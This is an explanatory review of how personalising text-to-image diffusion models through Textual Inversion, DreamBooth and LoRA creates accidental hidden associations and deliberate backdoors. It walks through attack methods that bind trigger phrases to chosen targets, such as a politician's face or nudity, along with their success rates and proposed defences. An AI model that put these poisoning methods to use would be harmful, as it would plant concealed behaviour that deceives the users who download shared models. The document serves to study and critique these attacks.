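# Hidden associations and backdoors introduced by personalising diffusion models

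## What does personalisation change in a diffusion model?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image remains. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned pictures, and anyone can download and alter some of them, such as the Stable Diffusion series. A general model can draw dogs, but it cannot draw one particular family's dog, because even a long description fits many animals. Personalisation teaches the general model (the base model) a new subject or style, typically from three to five pictures.

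Many people then share what they have trained. For example, one user teaches a base model a drawing style and uploads a small file, which another user downloads and loads into their own copy of the same base model. The second user gets a set of numbers and whatever description the first user chose to write. Nobody can tell at a glance from the numbers which words now lead to which images. The file may therefore carry a hidden association, a link between a prompt and image content that nobody has told the user about. Some hidden associations arise by accident in ordinary training, while others are deliberate. A deliberate one that stays inactive until a particular condition occurs is a backdoor. Both accidental and deliberate associations depend on how the model turns a prompt into an image, and on which part of that process a personalisation method changes.

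### From prompt to picture

The software first splits a prompt such as "a watercolour of a dog in the snow" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and finds each one in a fixed dictionary. Each dictionary entry has its own vector, called the token embedding. At this point "dog" has the same embedding as in any other prompt.

The text encoder, a language network, then processes the whole sequence and outputs one new vector per token. Each vector depends on the neighbouring words, so "dog" gets a different vector in "hot dog" than in "guard dog". A pair of ordinary words can therefore have an effect that neither word has alone.

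*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion is based on, in which the model generates images in a compressed form. An encoder shrinks an image to a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image. Generation begins with a latent of pure noise. At each step, the denoising network estimates the noise in the current latent, and the software removes part of it. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into the picture of the dog.

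The prompt steers this process through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. Each layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the half-finished image, one for each position in the latent. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the encoded prompt, one of each per token, and $d$ is the length of a key. The model compares each position's query with all the keys, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. Each position then receives the weighted average of the values. Where the picture is turning into ground, for example, the value for "snow" may dominate. Three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, produce the queries, keys and values, so changing these matrices changes what a word contributes to the image.

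The network acquires all this from one training objective, the noise-prediction loss:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y)\big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is its latent and $y$ is its caption. The noise $\epsilon$ is drawn at random from a normal distribution, the time step $t$ sets how much of it is mixed into the latent, and $z_t$ is the resulting noisy latent. The text encoder's output for the caption is $\tau_\theta(y)$, and the denoising network's estimate of the noise is $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The squared double bars give the squared distance between the true noise and the estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images, captions, noise samples and time steps.

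Training lowers this loss on whatever pairs of images and captions the trainer supplies. The loss has no term for what a caption should mean, so a mismatched pair counts as much as a matched one.

When the model generates an image, the software can also amplify the effect of the prompt through classifier-free guidance. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the software scales up the difference. This strengthens the prompt's unwanted effects as well as the intended ones.

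### Three ways to add a subject

Textual Inversion makes the smallest change. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, froze the whole model, added one entry to the dictionary, and searched for the embedding that best reproduced the user's pictures:

$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,c_\theta(y)\big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

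This is the noise-prediction loss again, with $c_\theta$ for the text encoder, but training updates only $v$, the vector of the new entry. The captions are neutral phrases such as "A photo of S\*", where S\* stands for the new entry. That entry is the identifier, the word or phrase to which personalisation binds the new subject. After training, the user can put it in any prompt, such as "an oil painting of S\*" or "S\* on the beach". A prompt without S\* goes through exactly the same calculations as before. However, the new vector can only make the frozen network generate what it is already able to draw.

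*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead changes the network's weights. It captions each picture of the subject with an identifier and a class noun, such as "a [V] dog", and continues training the model on these pairs. The class noun lets the model apply what it has already learned about dogs, such as how they look from behind, to the new subject. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the change is not confined to prompts that contain the identifier.

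DreamBooth's extra freedom produces a better likeness than Textual Inversion. Ruiz and colleagues tested 30 subjects and measured likeness with DINO, an image network trained without labels that distinguishes well between individuals of the same class. On Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth's images scored 0.668 against photographs of the subject and Textual Inversion's scored 0.569, while real photographs scored 0.774. DreamBooth also followed prompts more closely, with a CLIP score of 0.305 against 0.255. This score measures how well an image fits its prompt, using the cosine similarity between the vectors that CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, produces for each. In a study with 72 participants, DreamBooth received 68% of the majority votes on likeness and Textual Inversion received 22%.

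Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, make the same distinction between personalisation methods. Some add a vocabulary entry without changing the denoising network, while others keep the existing vocabulary and retrain the network.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a compact way to store changes to weights, and it combines readily with DreamBooth-style training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models. It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer with input $x$ computes

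$$h=W_0x+BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, then $A$ is $r \times d_{in}$ and $B$ is $d_{out} \times r$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the trainer chooses. Together, $A$ and $B$ hold $r(d_{in}+d_{out})$ numbers. For example, if a cross-attention layer turns text vectors of 768 numbers into keys of 1,280 numbers, its $W_0$ holds 768 × 1,280 = 983,040 weights. With $r=4$, $A$ holds 3,072 numbers and $B$ holds 5,120, for a total of 8,192, or 1/120 as many as $W_0$. The adapter is the file that stores these matrices for all the altered layers.

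A low-rank update also responds unevenly to different inputs. The matrix $A$ reduces every input to $r$ numbers, and if all of them come out as zero, the layer behaves as though the adapter were absent. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, write the squared size of the response to an input $z$ as

$$\|BAz\|_2^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,(v_j^{\top}z)^2$$

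where the $v_j$ are the input directions to which the update responds and the $\sigma_j$ are their strengths. In principle, then, an adapter can leave most prompts nearly alone and change a few of them a great deal.

### What users exchange

The three methods produce files of very different sizes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* that a Textual Inversion embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up around 30 KB and a full DreamBooth model more than 5 GB, over 150,000 times as much. Hu and colleagues report a 35 MB LoRA adapter for GPT-3, a language model that takes up 350 GB.

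| Method | What training changes | What the user downloads | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | One new token embedding | The embedding | About 30 KB (Stable Diffusion 1.5) |
| DreamBooth with full fine-tuning | The model's weights | A complete model | More than 5 GB |
| LoRA | Matrices $A$ and $B$ for each altered layer | The adapter | 35 MB (GPT-3, a language model) |

The 10,000-fold reduction in trainable parameters for GPT-3 does not apply to image models. It was that large because GPT-3's matrices are far wider than the one in the worked example, and because Hu and colleagues altered only two kinds of matrix. An image adapter's size also depends on its rank and on how many layers it changes.

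The Stable Diffusion family was still a common base for research in 2026. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) personalised versions 1.5, 2.1 and 3.5, and *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0. Researchers probably stay with old versions partly to compare their results with earlier ones, so hobbyists may well prefer different versions.

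Some image models accept a reference picture along with the prompt, so their users don't need to train a model or download a file. In 2022, Gal and colleagues compared Textual Inversion with an early example, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which made appealing versions of well-known, simple objects but struggled with the distinctive details of personal ones. That comparison is a poor guide to current models. It is unclear how much fine-tuning these models have since replaced, but people still fine-tune. In October 2026, Qiu and colleagues still described LoRA as widely used for personalising image models. They cite a study of CivitAI, a site where people share LoRA files, that covered 221,304 model assets and flagged 33,804 of them as targeting real individuals.

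### Side effects of honest personalisation

Personalisation can create unintended associations even when the trainer means no harm. The best-known case involves the class noun. When DreamBooth is used to teach a model a particular dog, every caption contains "dog" next to the identifier, and the basic loss does not tie the new appearance to the identifier alone. The model partly associates that appearance with "dog" and gradually loses the ability to draw other dogs. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift.

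Their remedy is the prior-preservation loss. Before fine-tuning, the base model generates its own pictures for the plain prompt "a dog", and training then mixes these with the user's photographs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\left\|\hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon,\,c)-x\right\|_2^2+\lambda\,w_{t'}\left\|\hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_{t'}x_{pr}+\sigma_{t'}\epsilon',\,c_{pr})-x_{pr}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

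Ruiz and colleagues write the loss in terms of the clean image that the network predicts, $\hat{x}_\theta$, instead of the noise. In the first term, $x$ is a photograph of the subject and $c$ is the encoded caption "a [V] dog". In the second, $x_{pr}$ is an image of a dog generated by the base model and $c_{pr}$ is the encoded prompt "a dog". The factors $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ set the mix of image and noise, $w$ weights the time steps, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. The first term teaches the model the new subject, while the second keeps the meaning of the class noun "dog" close to what it was.

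To test the remedy, Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Imagen model on 15 subjects, with and without the prior-preservation term. They then asked for random members of each subject's class and measured how much the images resembled the subject. The score was 0.664 without the term and 0.493 with it. Without the term, images meant to show the subject scored 0.712, so requests for any dog produced images that resembled the specific dog almost as much as requests for that dog did. With the term, images meant to show the subject scored only slightly lower, at 0.684, and the gap between the two kinds of request grew from about 0.05 to about 0.19. Ruiz and colleagues report no score for the base model, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.493 is drift and how much is the ordinary resemblance between members of a class.

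A word's old meaning can also affect how the model depicts the new subject. Ruiz and colleagues argue that everyday English words make poor identifiers because training must first detach them from their existing meanings, but they did not measure this. They did test class nouns on five subjects, and likeness was 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When they labelled a backpack as a "can", some of the backpacks came out cylindrical. A word's earlier associations evidently persist through a short training run and blend with the new ones, which matters to anyone trying to tie ordinary words to unrelated pictures.

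Textual Inversion avoids language drift because it leaves the model's weights and all other embeddings unchanged, but its new word can still crowd out the rest of a prompt. *Mitigating Semantic Collapse in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment* (2025) attributes this to training the embedding without constraints, which lets the word gradually absorb visual detail, lose its meaning as a word, and dominate the image. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) adds that the new subject can replace related classes in the same prompt even when their embeddings haven't changed.

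Changes to the weights can also affect concepts that appear nowhere in the training captions. Laria and colleagues looked for such damage after DreamBooth training on ten subjects. For each class in a test collection, such as a species of flower, they had the model generate 240 pictures, averaged their CLIP vectors, and used the average to classify real photographs. If personalisation has damaged the model's representation of a species, photographs of that species are misclassified. On a collection of 102 flower species, Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost 2.88 percentage points of accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 12.21. For version 3.5, the average loss was only 0.21 points, but the standard deviation was still 10.72. Laria and colleagues take the spread to mean that a few classes suffer badly while most are fine. But the spread includes gains as well as losses, so it is better evidence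 of instability than of damage.

Laria and colleagues also built a tool that searches for the words whose images differ most between a base model and its personalised version. After training on a dog, the list for version 2.1 included "dog", "woman" and "car", and the list for version 3.5 included "bible", "dragon" and "devil". When they generated image pairs from the same prompts and starting noise, the CLIP similarity between the two models was 0.81 both for the words that had supposedly changed most in version 3.5 and for those that had supposedly changed least, so the version 3.5 list deserves little weight. In version 1.5, the similarity was 0.81 for the most changed words and 0.85 for the least changed. An unaltered model would score 1, so the experiment shows that personalisation on one dog altered the images for many unrelated words, but it is less informative about which words changed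 most.

Personalisation can also bring back content that a developer has deliberately removed. Concept erasure edits a finished model so that it no longer produces, for example, nudity, weapons or a certain person. Li and colleagues erased "gun" with several published methods, personalised each erased model on four pictures of a dog, and then prompted it for guns again. With ESD, which erases by fine-tuning, the share of failed erasures rose from 0.02 to 0.24 after DreamBooth and to 0.06 after LoRA. With UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights by a direct formula, it rose from 0.08 to 0.10 after both DreamBooth and LoRA.

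LoRA no longer looked mild under a harder test using adversarial prompts, which attackers optimise to bring back erased content. ESD's failure rate rose from 0.20 to 0.51 after DreamBooth and to 0.60 after LoRA. On a second adversarial test, the rate fell from 0.47 to 0.24 after DreamBooth, so the measured effect depends a good deal on the test used.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found larger reversals under heavier fine-tuning. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities. When they used ESD for the erasing, a face classifier recognised the erased people in 14.4% of images before this training and 95.0% after it. With MACE, a hybrid method, the share rose from 4.2% to 39.1%, and with UCE from 0.1% to 0.4%. The new training pictures were similar to the erased ones, and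 there were more of them than in ordinary personalisation, so these results do not predict the effect of personalising a model with four photographs of a dog.

Their explanation is that erasure suppresses a concept along certain directions in the space of weights, and later training moves the weights along its own directions. If the two sets of directions overlap at all, some of the suppressed ability returns. They prove this for a simplified linear model, but whether the proof extends to real networks is an open question. In one variant, they erased several kinds of object and fine-tuned the model on others. A request for an aeroplane then produced a car, which was one of the erased objects. Four of the seven erasure methods showed this fault on at least one task. The fault is a hidden association that arose without an attacker, because the prompt leads to content that the user did not request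 and the developer had tried to remove.

### Describing and measuring a backdoor

Unlike these accidents, someone creates a backdoor deliberately, and it takes effect only under a particular condition. This condition, called the trigger, is usually a word or phrase in the prompt, and the content it makes the model produce is the target. In one example, Huang and colleagues trained a model on pictures that did not match their captions. The trigger is "beautiful car" and the target is a particular Chow Chow dog. Prompts without that phrase still produce ordinary images.

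The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images from triggered prompts that show the target. If 80 of 100 such images contain the Chow Chow, the rate is 80%. Researchers also check images from clean prompts, because a model that drew the Chow Chow for every prompt would score 100% even though its backdoor would be obvious. The abbreviation can be confusing because Li and colleagues use it for failed erasure, which involves no trigger.

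Defences are also measured by their false positive rate, the share of clean prompts, models or adapters that a detector wrongly flags. On a site with as many files as the CivitAI study covered, a rate of 1% would mean up to about 2,200 false alarms.

Researchers mostly report the general quality of a model's images using the CLIP score and the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from two sets of images, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike. Neither metric is sensitive to a change that affects only a few prompts. In a concept-erasure example from Laria and colleagues, one method shifted FID by only 3.6 but reduced accuracy on a single class of everyday objects by 18.9 points. A backdoor that responds to one phrase would affect these overall scores even less.

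## How can a few mismatched images plant a backdoor?

The noise-prediction loss does not depend on whether a caption is true, so anyone who can personalise a model can try to plant a backdoor in it by running the same procedure on pictures that do not match their phrase. Huang and colleagues, who published this finding at the AAAI conference in 2024, say they were the first to point it out.

In the "beautiful car" example, the attacker captions photographs of the Chow Chow "beautiful car". An honest trainer would caption them "[V] dog", where [V] is a made-up word. In another example, the attacker captions pictures of a pink backpack "[V] dog", and the model then produces the backpack when asked for a "[V] dog".

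Personalisation suits attackers for the same reasons it suits hobbyists. It needs only a handful of pictures and, according to Huang and colleagues, tens of minutes on one graphics card. It is also designed to capture specific individuals, which they consider the more serious problem because a picture of a president is more likely to cause trouble than a picture of an unspecified person. In one demonstration, the phrase "young people" produces Donald Trump's face.

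The attacker in this scenario trains a model and publishes it on a sharing site, but afterwards cannot control it or know what users will type.

### Two places to store the link

Huang and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. Both minimise the noise-prediction loss on the same mismatched pairs, but they train different parts of the model. The new-token attack ("nouveau-token" in their paper) follows Textual Inversion and trains only an added embedding. The existing-token attack ("legacy-token") follows DreamBooth and retrains the denoising network.

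In the new-token version, the attacker adds one entry to the model's dictionary and labels it "beautiful car". When a prompt contains that phrase, the software uses the new entry instead of the separate entries for "beautiful" and "car". Training adjusts the new entry's vector until the frozen network draws the Chow Chow in response to it. The network could already draw dogs of this kind, and the vector works like a very exact description of one of them. The label has almost no influence on the picture because the network receives only the encoded vectors, not the phrase's spelling.

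As with any Textual Inversion embedding, prompts that do not use the new entry, such as "a photo of a red car" and "a beautiful sunset", are unaffected. This is true only if training changes nothing except the one vector. Huang and colleagues describe the text encoder as the part that this method trains, but if the attacker retrained the whole encoder, the images for every prompt could change.

The existing-token version has no spare entry to work with. "Beautiful" and "car" enter the text encoder as the familiar words they are, and the denoising network has to learn a new response to them with weights that it also uses for other prompts. If training changes these weights, $\theta$, by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the noise estimate for some other prompt, with encoding $c'$, shifts by approximately

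$$\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t,t,c')-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')\approx\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')}{\partial\theta}\,\Delta\theta$$

The shift is zero only if the other prompt is insensitive to that change. "A red car" relies on many of the same weights as "a beautiful car", so it will usually shift too.

Huang and colleagues attribute the attack's unreliability to a conflict between the base model, which has learned to draw a car when given a phrase containing "car", and the new training pairs, which train it to draw one specific dog instead. They argue that the model therefore sometimes draws a car and sometimes the dog. This is plausible, although they inferred it from the images and did not examine the network's internal calculations. Nothing in the loss rewards drawing cars once all the training pictures show dogs. The old meaning presumably survives because a short training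 run does not finish overwriting it, much as Ruiz and colleagues' mislabelled backpack kept some of the shape of a can.

Their sample images fit this account. After the new-token attack, prompts containing only one of the words "beautiful" and "car" still produce normal images, as do prompts containing "dog". After the existing-token attack, "beautiful car" produces the Chow Chow only some of the time, and the images for prompts containing just one of the two words change too. But the new-token attack can also leave visible traces. When Huang and colleagues bound the made-up word "[V]" to a particular can and prompted for a "[V] car", they got cars with a texture like the can's.

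### Success rates and collateral damage

Huang and colleagues ran both attacks on the same Stable Diffusion model, using public code from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and software. Each attack used four to six pictures of one object. The triggers were "[V] car" and "[V] fridge". To measure success, they generated 100 images from a single triggered prompt and used CLIP to classify each image as closer to the class named in the trigger or the class of the target.

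In tests with five targets, backdoors planted with Textual Inversion worked in 99% to 100% of images. Those planted with DreamBooth worked in 44% to 100%, with the lowest rate for a bowl triggered by "[V] car". In another test with 15 targets, Textual Inversion's success rate averaged 99.3% and was never below 93%.

DreamBooth does better in the larger test than the paper's description of it suggests. Its success rate averages 92% over the same 30 combinations of trigger and target. By success rate alone, this existing-token attack was less reliable with "[V] car", where it averaged 85%, than with "[V] fridge", where it averaged 99%.

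The results for ordinary prompts change that conclusion. Huang and colleagues prompted ten poisoned models of each kind for everyday objects, without any trigger, and used CLIP to check whether the images showed the requested object. The table gives the share that did. The averages exclude any model whose target was the requested object.

| Ordinary request | Untouched base model | After the new-token attack | After the existing-token attack |
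|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Bowl | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Can | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Clock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Dog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Fridge | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

The FID scores show a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues compared each set of images with a reference set from the base model. A second set from the base model, made with different starting noise, scored between 6 and 18 depending on the object, which shows how much the score varies by chance. The new-token models scored in the same range, while the existing-token models scored between 67 and 95.

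The existing-token attack looked so successful with "[V] fridge" because the models had lost the ordinary meaning of "fridge". The five DreamBooth models trained on that trigger produced the target in 89% to 100% of triggered images. But when the prompt said "fridge" without [V], at most 2% of their images showed one, so [V] was probably making little difference. Counting such a model as a near-perfect backdoor is misleading, because a user would notice the fault on the first request for a fridge.

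### When only some of the pictures are wrong

A further experiment mixed mismatched and matched pictures in training sets of six. Some pictures showed a dog, and the rest showed what the caption named, such as ordinary cars that the clean base model had generated. The table gives the share of triggered images that CLIP classified as dogs.

| Dog pictures out of six | New-token, "[V] car" | New-token, "[V] fridge" | Existing-token, "[V] car" | Existing-token, "[V] fridge" |
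|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The matched pictures counteract the mismatched ones. In the new-token attack, a single vector is fitted to all six pictures, and it rarely produces a dog until dogs make up half the set. In the existing-token attack on "car", including one matched picture cut the success rate from 77% to 15%, while the attack on "fridge" succeeded completely once four of the six pictures were dogs. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two words. Perhaps the base model was trained on far more pictures of cars than fridges, which makes the meaning it learned for "car" harder to overwrite.

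In this experiment, the number of car pictures rises as the number of dog pictures falls, so it measures how well the attack withstands dilution, not how many pictures an attacker needs. Huang and colleagues say elsewhere that one picture can be enough, but here a single dog picture was always used alongside five matched ones, and they report no success rate for training on one picture alone.

Judging by these numbers, a hobbyist who accidentally leaves one wrong picture in a set of six probably won't create a hidden association this strong, at least with objects as distinct as dogs and cars.

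### How far do the conclusions hold?

The damage to ordinary prompts may be due in large part to how Huang and colleagues ran DreamBooth. They never mention prior preservation, DreamBooth's remedy for language drift, and say only that they followed the default settings of Hugging Face's code. If they trained without prior preservation, the disappearance of ordinary fridges is an extreme case of language drift.

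It is hard to predict how the remedy would affect the attack. The network would train on ordinary fridges captioned "a fridge" alongside dogs captioned "[V] fridge", which would encourage it to distinguish the two captions. The backdoor could then become much less conspicuous. But the ordinary fridge images might also lower the attack's success rate, and they would do little to protect other objects, such as backpacks or clocks. The conclusion that existing-token attacks are too destructive to be useful therefore applies to the training that Huang and colleagues ran, but may not apply to a more careful version.

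They also compared the poisoned models only with an untouched base model. Because they didn't include a model trained with DreamBooth on correctly captioned pictures, their results don't show how much of the damage comes from the mismatch and how much from fine-tuning itself. Laria and colleagues' test on flower species, described above, found an average loss of about 3 percentage points after unpoisoned DreamBooth training, whereas the losses here range from 54 to 89 points. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the gap makes it unlikely that ordinary fine-tuning damage of the kind Laria and colleagues saw explains the whole loss.

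CLIP sorted the images into only two classes, dog and car, which slightly overstates the attack's success. Any dog counted as a success, whether or not it was the right Chow Chow, and an image that looked like neither a dog nor a car still had to go into one of the two classes. The rates show that the model drew the wrong kind of object, but the evidence for the more alarming claim, that the attack can reproduce one chosen individual, comes from sample images. With 100 images, sampling error could also easily make a measured rate of 44% ten points too high or too low, although it makes no difference to rates close to 100%.

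All of these success rates come from prompts with a single pattern, "A photo of a" followed by the trigger. For other patterns, Huang and colleagues show only example images, in which "[V] fridge" still produces the target backpack in an oil painting, in a room and on a river. These images give their claim some support, but a few chosen examples cannot establish a success rate. Textual Inversion embeddings tend to dominate a prompt, which suggests that a new-token trigger would often still work in longer sentences. It is an open question how often it would work in the long, crowded prompts that many users write.

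The sentence pattern may matter even more for ordinary prompts, where the paper's example images and its measurements conflict. In the examples, a DreamBooth model with the trigger "[V] car" and a dog as its target still draws normal cars for "a photo of a car on a road", and Huang and colleagues conclude that the word "car" kept its meaning. But when they measured a model with the same trigger and the same kind of target on the prompt "a photo of car", only 15% of the images showed a car. The words "on a road" may have made the model more likely to draw a car, or the example images may not be typical. Either way, passing a check with one prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will pass with another.

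The success rates also don't cover "beautiful car", because all of them are for triggers that contain the made-up word [V]. The paper has only pictures for triggers made of everyday words, which users might type by chance. This gap is minor for the new-token attack, because the network's response depends on the learned vector and hardly at all on the label. It is bigger for the existing-token attack, because training must override the meaning "beautiful" already has, and the word appears in so many other prompts that any damage to it would soon show.

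### What has to reach the user

A new-token trigger works only if the user loads the added vector and the software treats "beautiful car" as a single new dictionary entry. The attack does not change the base model's denoising network. If the user takes only that network from the attacker's package and combines it with a standard dictionary and text encoder, the software reads the phrase as two ordinary words and the model draws a car.

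A small embedding file can deliver both the vector and its label, but it hides the attack poorly. People normally load such a file to use the one new word it provides, so they notice at once if that word produces a dog instead of the car in the description. The attack is harder to notice in a complete model, where the extra entry is one among tens of thousands.

Huang and colleagues imagine an artist who downloads a poisoned model and personalises it with pictures of a pet, using the identifier "[V] dog". The artist then asks for "[V] dog standing on the beautiful lawn", unaware that "beautiful lawn" is a trigger for a naked person, and publishes the embarrassing result. In a second example, the trigger is the word "miner" and the target is a Black miner, so that a company using the model appears to discriminate. This example doesn't fit the attack they recommend. They say that existing dictionary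 entries cannot be redefined, so if "miner" is already an entry, only the unreliable existing-token attack could use it. They did not run either scenario, so they did not test whether a backdoor survives when the user personalises the model again.

They are also rather pessimistic about the defence, saying that checking the added entries would be effective but that users do not know which entries are new. However, the dictionaries of the public Stable Diffusion models are available to anyone, and a program can list the differences between two dictionaries almost instantly. An added entry does not prove bad intent, since honest personalisation adds entries too, but users can try the corresponding phrases first. An existing-token backdoor leaves the dictionary unchanged, so this comparison would not help users find it.

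### Other ways to insert a backdoor

Other researchers have planted backdoors by training for longer, altering the text encoder or editing weights directly. Their methods help show which weaknesses are specific to personalisation and which attackers can exploit without it.

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, introduced a method called BadT2I. It can stamp a small patch onto every triggered image, change the style, or replace one kind of object with another. To make a request for a dog produce a cat, the attacker collects ordinary pictures of cats with their captions. The attacker changes "cat" to "dog" in each caption and adds the trigger. A frozen copy of the clean model serves as a teacher, and training minimises

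$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{tr})-\hat{\epsilon}(z_t,t,c_{cat})\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent of a cat picture, $c_{cat}$ is its original caption, encoded, $c_{tr}$ is the altered caption with the trigger, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the teacher's estimate of the noise. The altered model learns to respond to the triggered request for a dog the way the clean model responds to a request for a cat.

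A second term deals with spill-over:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{dog})-\hat{\epsilon}(z_t,t,c_{dog})\right\|_2^2\right]$$

This term uses real pictures of dogs with their ordinary captions and penalises the model for responding to them differently from the teacher. Huang and colleagues describe nothing comparable for the existing-token attack. The penalty serves a similar purpose to prior preservation, and it shows that an attacker can try to limit spill-over.

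The object version of BadT2I uses up to 500 pairs of pictures and captions, more than personalisation needs. Huang and colleagues object that it takes long to train and produces only broad classes, with a different cat each time. The classes are broad because the teacher can pass on only what the clean model already associates with the word "cat". Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training itself, either as a contractor who trains a model for a customer or as the publisher of a model that others will fine-tune. The name "data poisoning" may therefore mislead, since it suggests that the attacker slips bad pictures into somebody else's collection.

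In *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting instead altered the text encoder, so that a prompt containing the trigger produces an image that matches a hidden description or has an added attribute. The denoising network is unchanged, but it receives a misleading encoding of the prompt.

This resembles the new-token attack, since both change the input to the denoising network and leave the network itself unchanged. Zhai and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both criticise *Rickrolling the Artist* for attacking the encoder, which they say gives limited power over the final image. This criticism seems inconsistent with Huang and colleagues' own preference for Textual Inversion, which does not change the denoising network either. The difference is that the encoder attack uses a text description, which can specify a Chow Chow, while Textual Inversion uses a vector fitted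 to photographs, which can specify something close to a particular Chow Chow.

In *EvilEdit* (2024), Wang, Guo and colleagues edited the model's weights directly, without a long training run. They claim in the subtitle to plant a backdoor "in One Second". Their approach is similar to the direct formula that UCE uses to erase concepts, but has the opposite aim. It does not need a large set of training pictures, but Lyu, Xu and colleagues note in *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) that it depends on the precision of the editing technique and does not adapt easily to different models.

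### Why later papers report lower rates

Two later papers reran some of these attacks to compare them with their own attacks on adapters. Both report a lower success rate for the personalisation attack than the 99.3% in the original study. The table also includes their results for BadT2I and EvilEdit.

| Attack | Lyu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | *LoRango*, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 75.2% | 54.1% |
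| Personalisation | 82.5% | 89.6% |
| EvilEdit | 98.3% | 73.2% |

Lyu and colleagues used the trigger "cool car" with three targets, a cat, a dog and a plane. They generated 5,000 triggered images for each target and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images, to check whether each one showed the target. They do not say whether they used the new-token or the existing-token version of the attack, but it was almost certainly the existing-token version. They list 860 million altered parameters, the same number as for the whole network in BadT2I, while Textual Inversion changes a single vector of 768 numbers in this model.

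The 82.5% should therefore be compared with Huang and colleagues' DreamBooth results, which average 85% for "[V] car". The two figures are close despite the different trigger, targets and judge, so on this comparison the later result confirms the earlier one. It also shows some of the same damage to ordinary images, which was worse than with the other two attacks. The personalised model's images had an FID of 28.5, against about 16 for BadT2I and EvilEdit.

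*LoRango* (2026) reports 89.6% on SDXL, a larger model in the Stable Diffusion family, from 3,000 images. It does not name the version either, but it lists 768 million altered parameters out of 2.57 billion, far too many for Textual Inversion. The paper also notes that its baselines use different trigger protocols, so even the figures in its own column are not a strict ranking.

The ranking of the attacks isn't stable. EvilEdit beats personalisation by almost 16 points in one column and loses to it by more than 16 in the other. The base models and tests differ. Researchers who rerun an older attack to show that a new one is better also have little incentive to make the older one perform as well as it can. Huang and colleagues compare their 99.3% with a rate of 69.4% for BadT2I but don't describe a shared test, so the same caution applies.

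Neither later paper seems to have rerun the new-token attack, so the evidence for its near-perfect success rate is still the original experiment, which used two triggers and one sentence pattern. The method itself explains why the attack leaves other prompts alone, so that point doesn't need a benchmark. Lyu and colleagues raise the more practical objection that all three attacks in the table require the victim to download a compromised base model. This is not strictly true of a new-token trigger, which fits into a small embedding file. It does apply to the existing-token attack as Huang and colleagues tested it, because that backdoor is spread through the weights of a complete denoising network.

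## Can a small adapter hide a backdoor and still do its advertised job?

An adapter spreads more easily than a complete model because people routinely load strangers' adapters onto a base model they already have. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face examined 10,000 image-generation checkpoints in June 2026 and found that more than 70% were based on LoRA.

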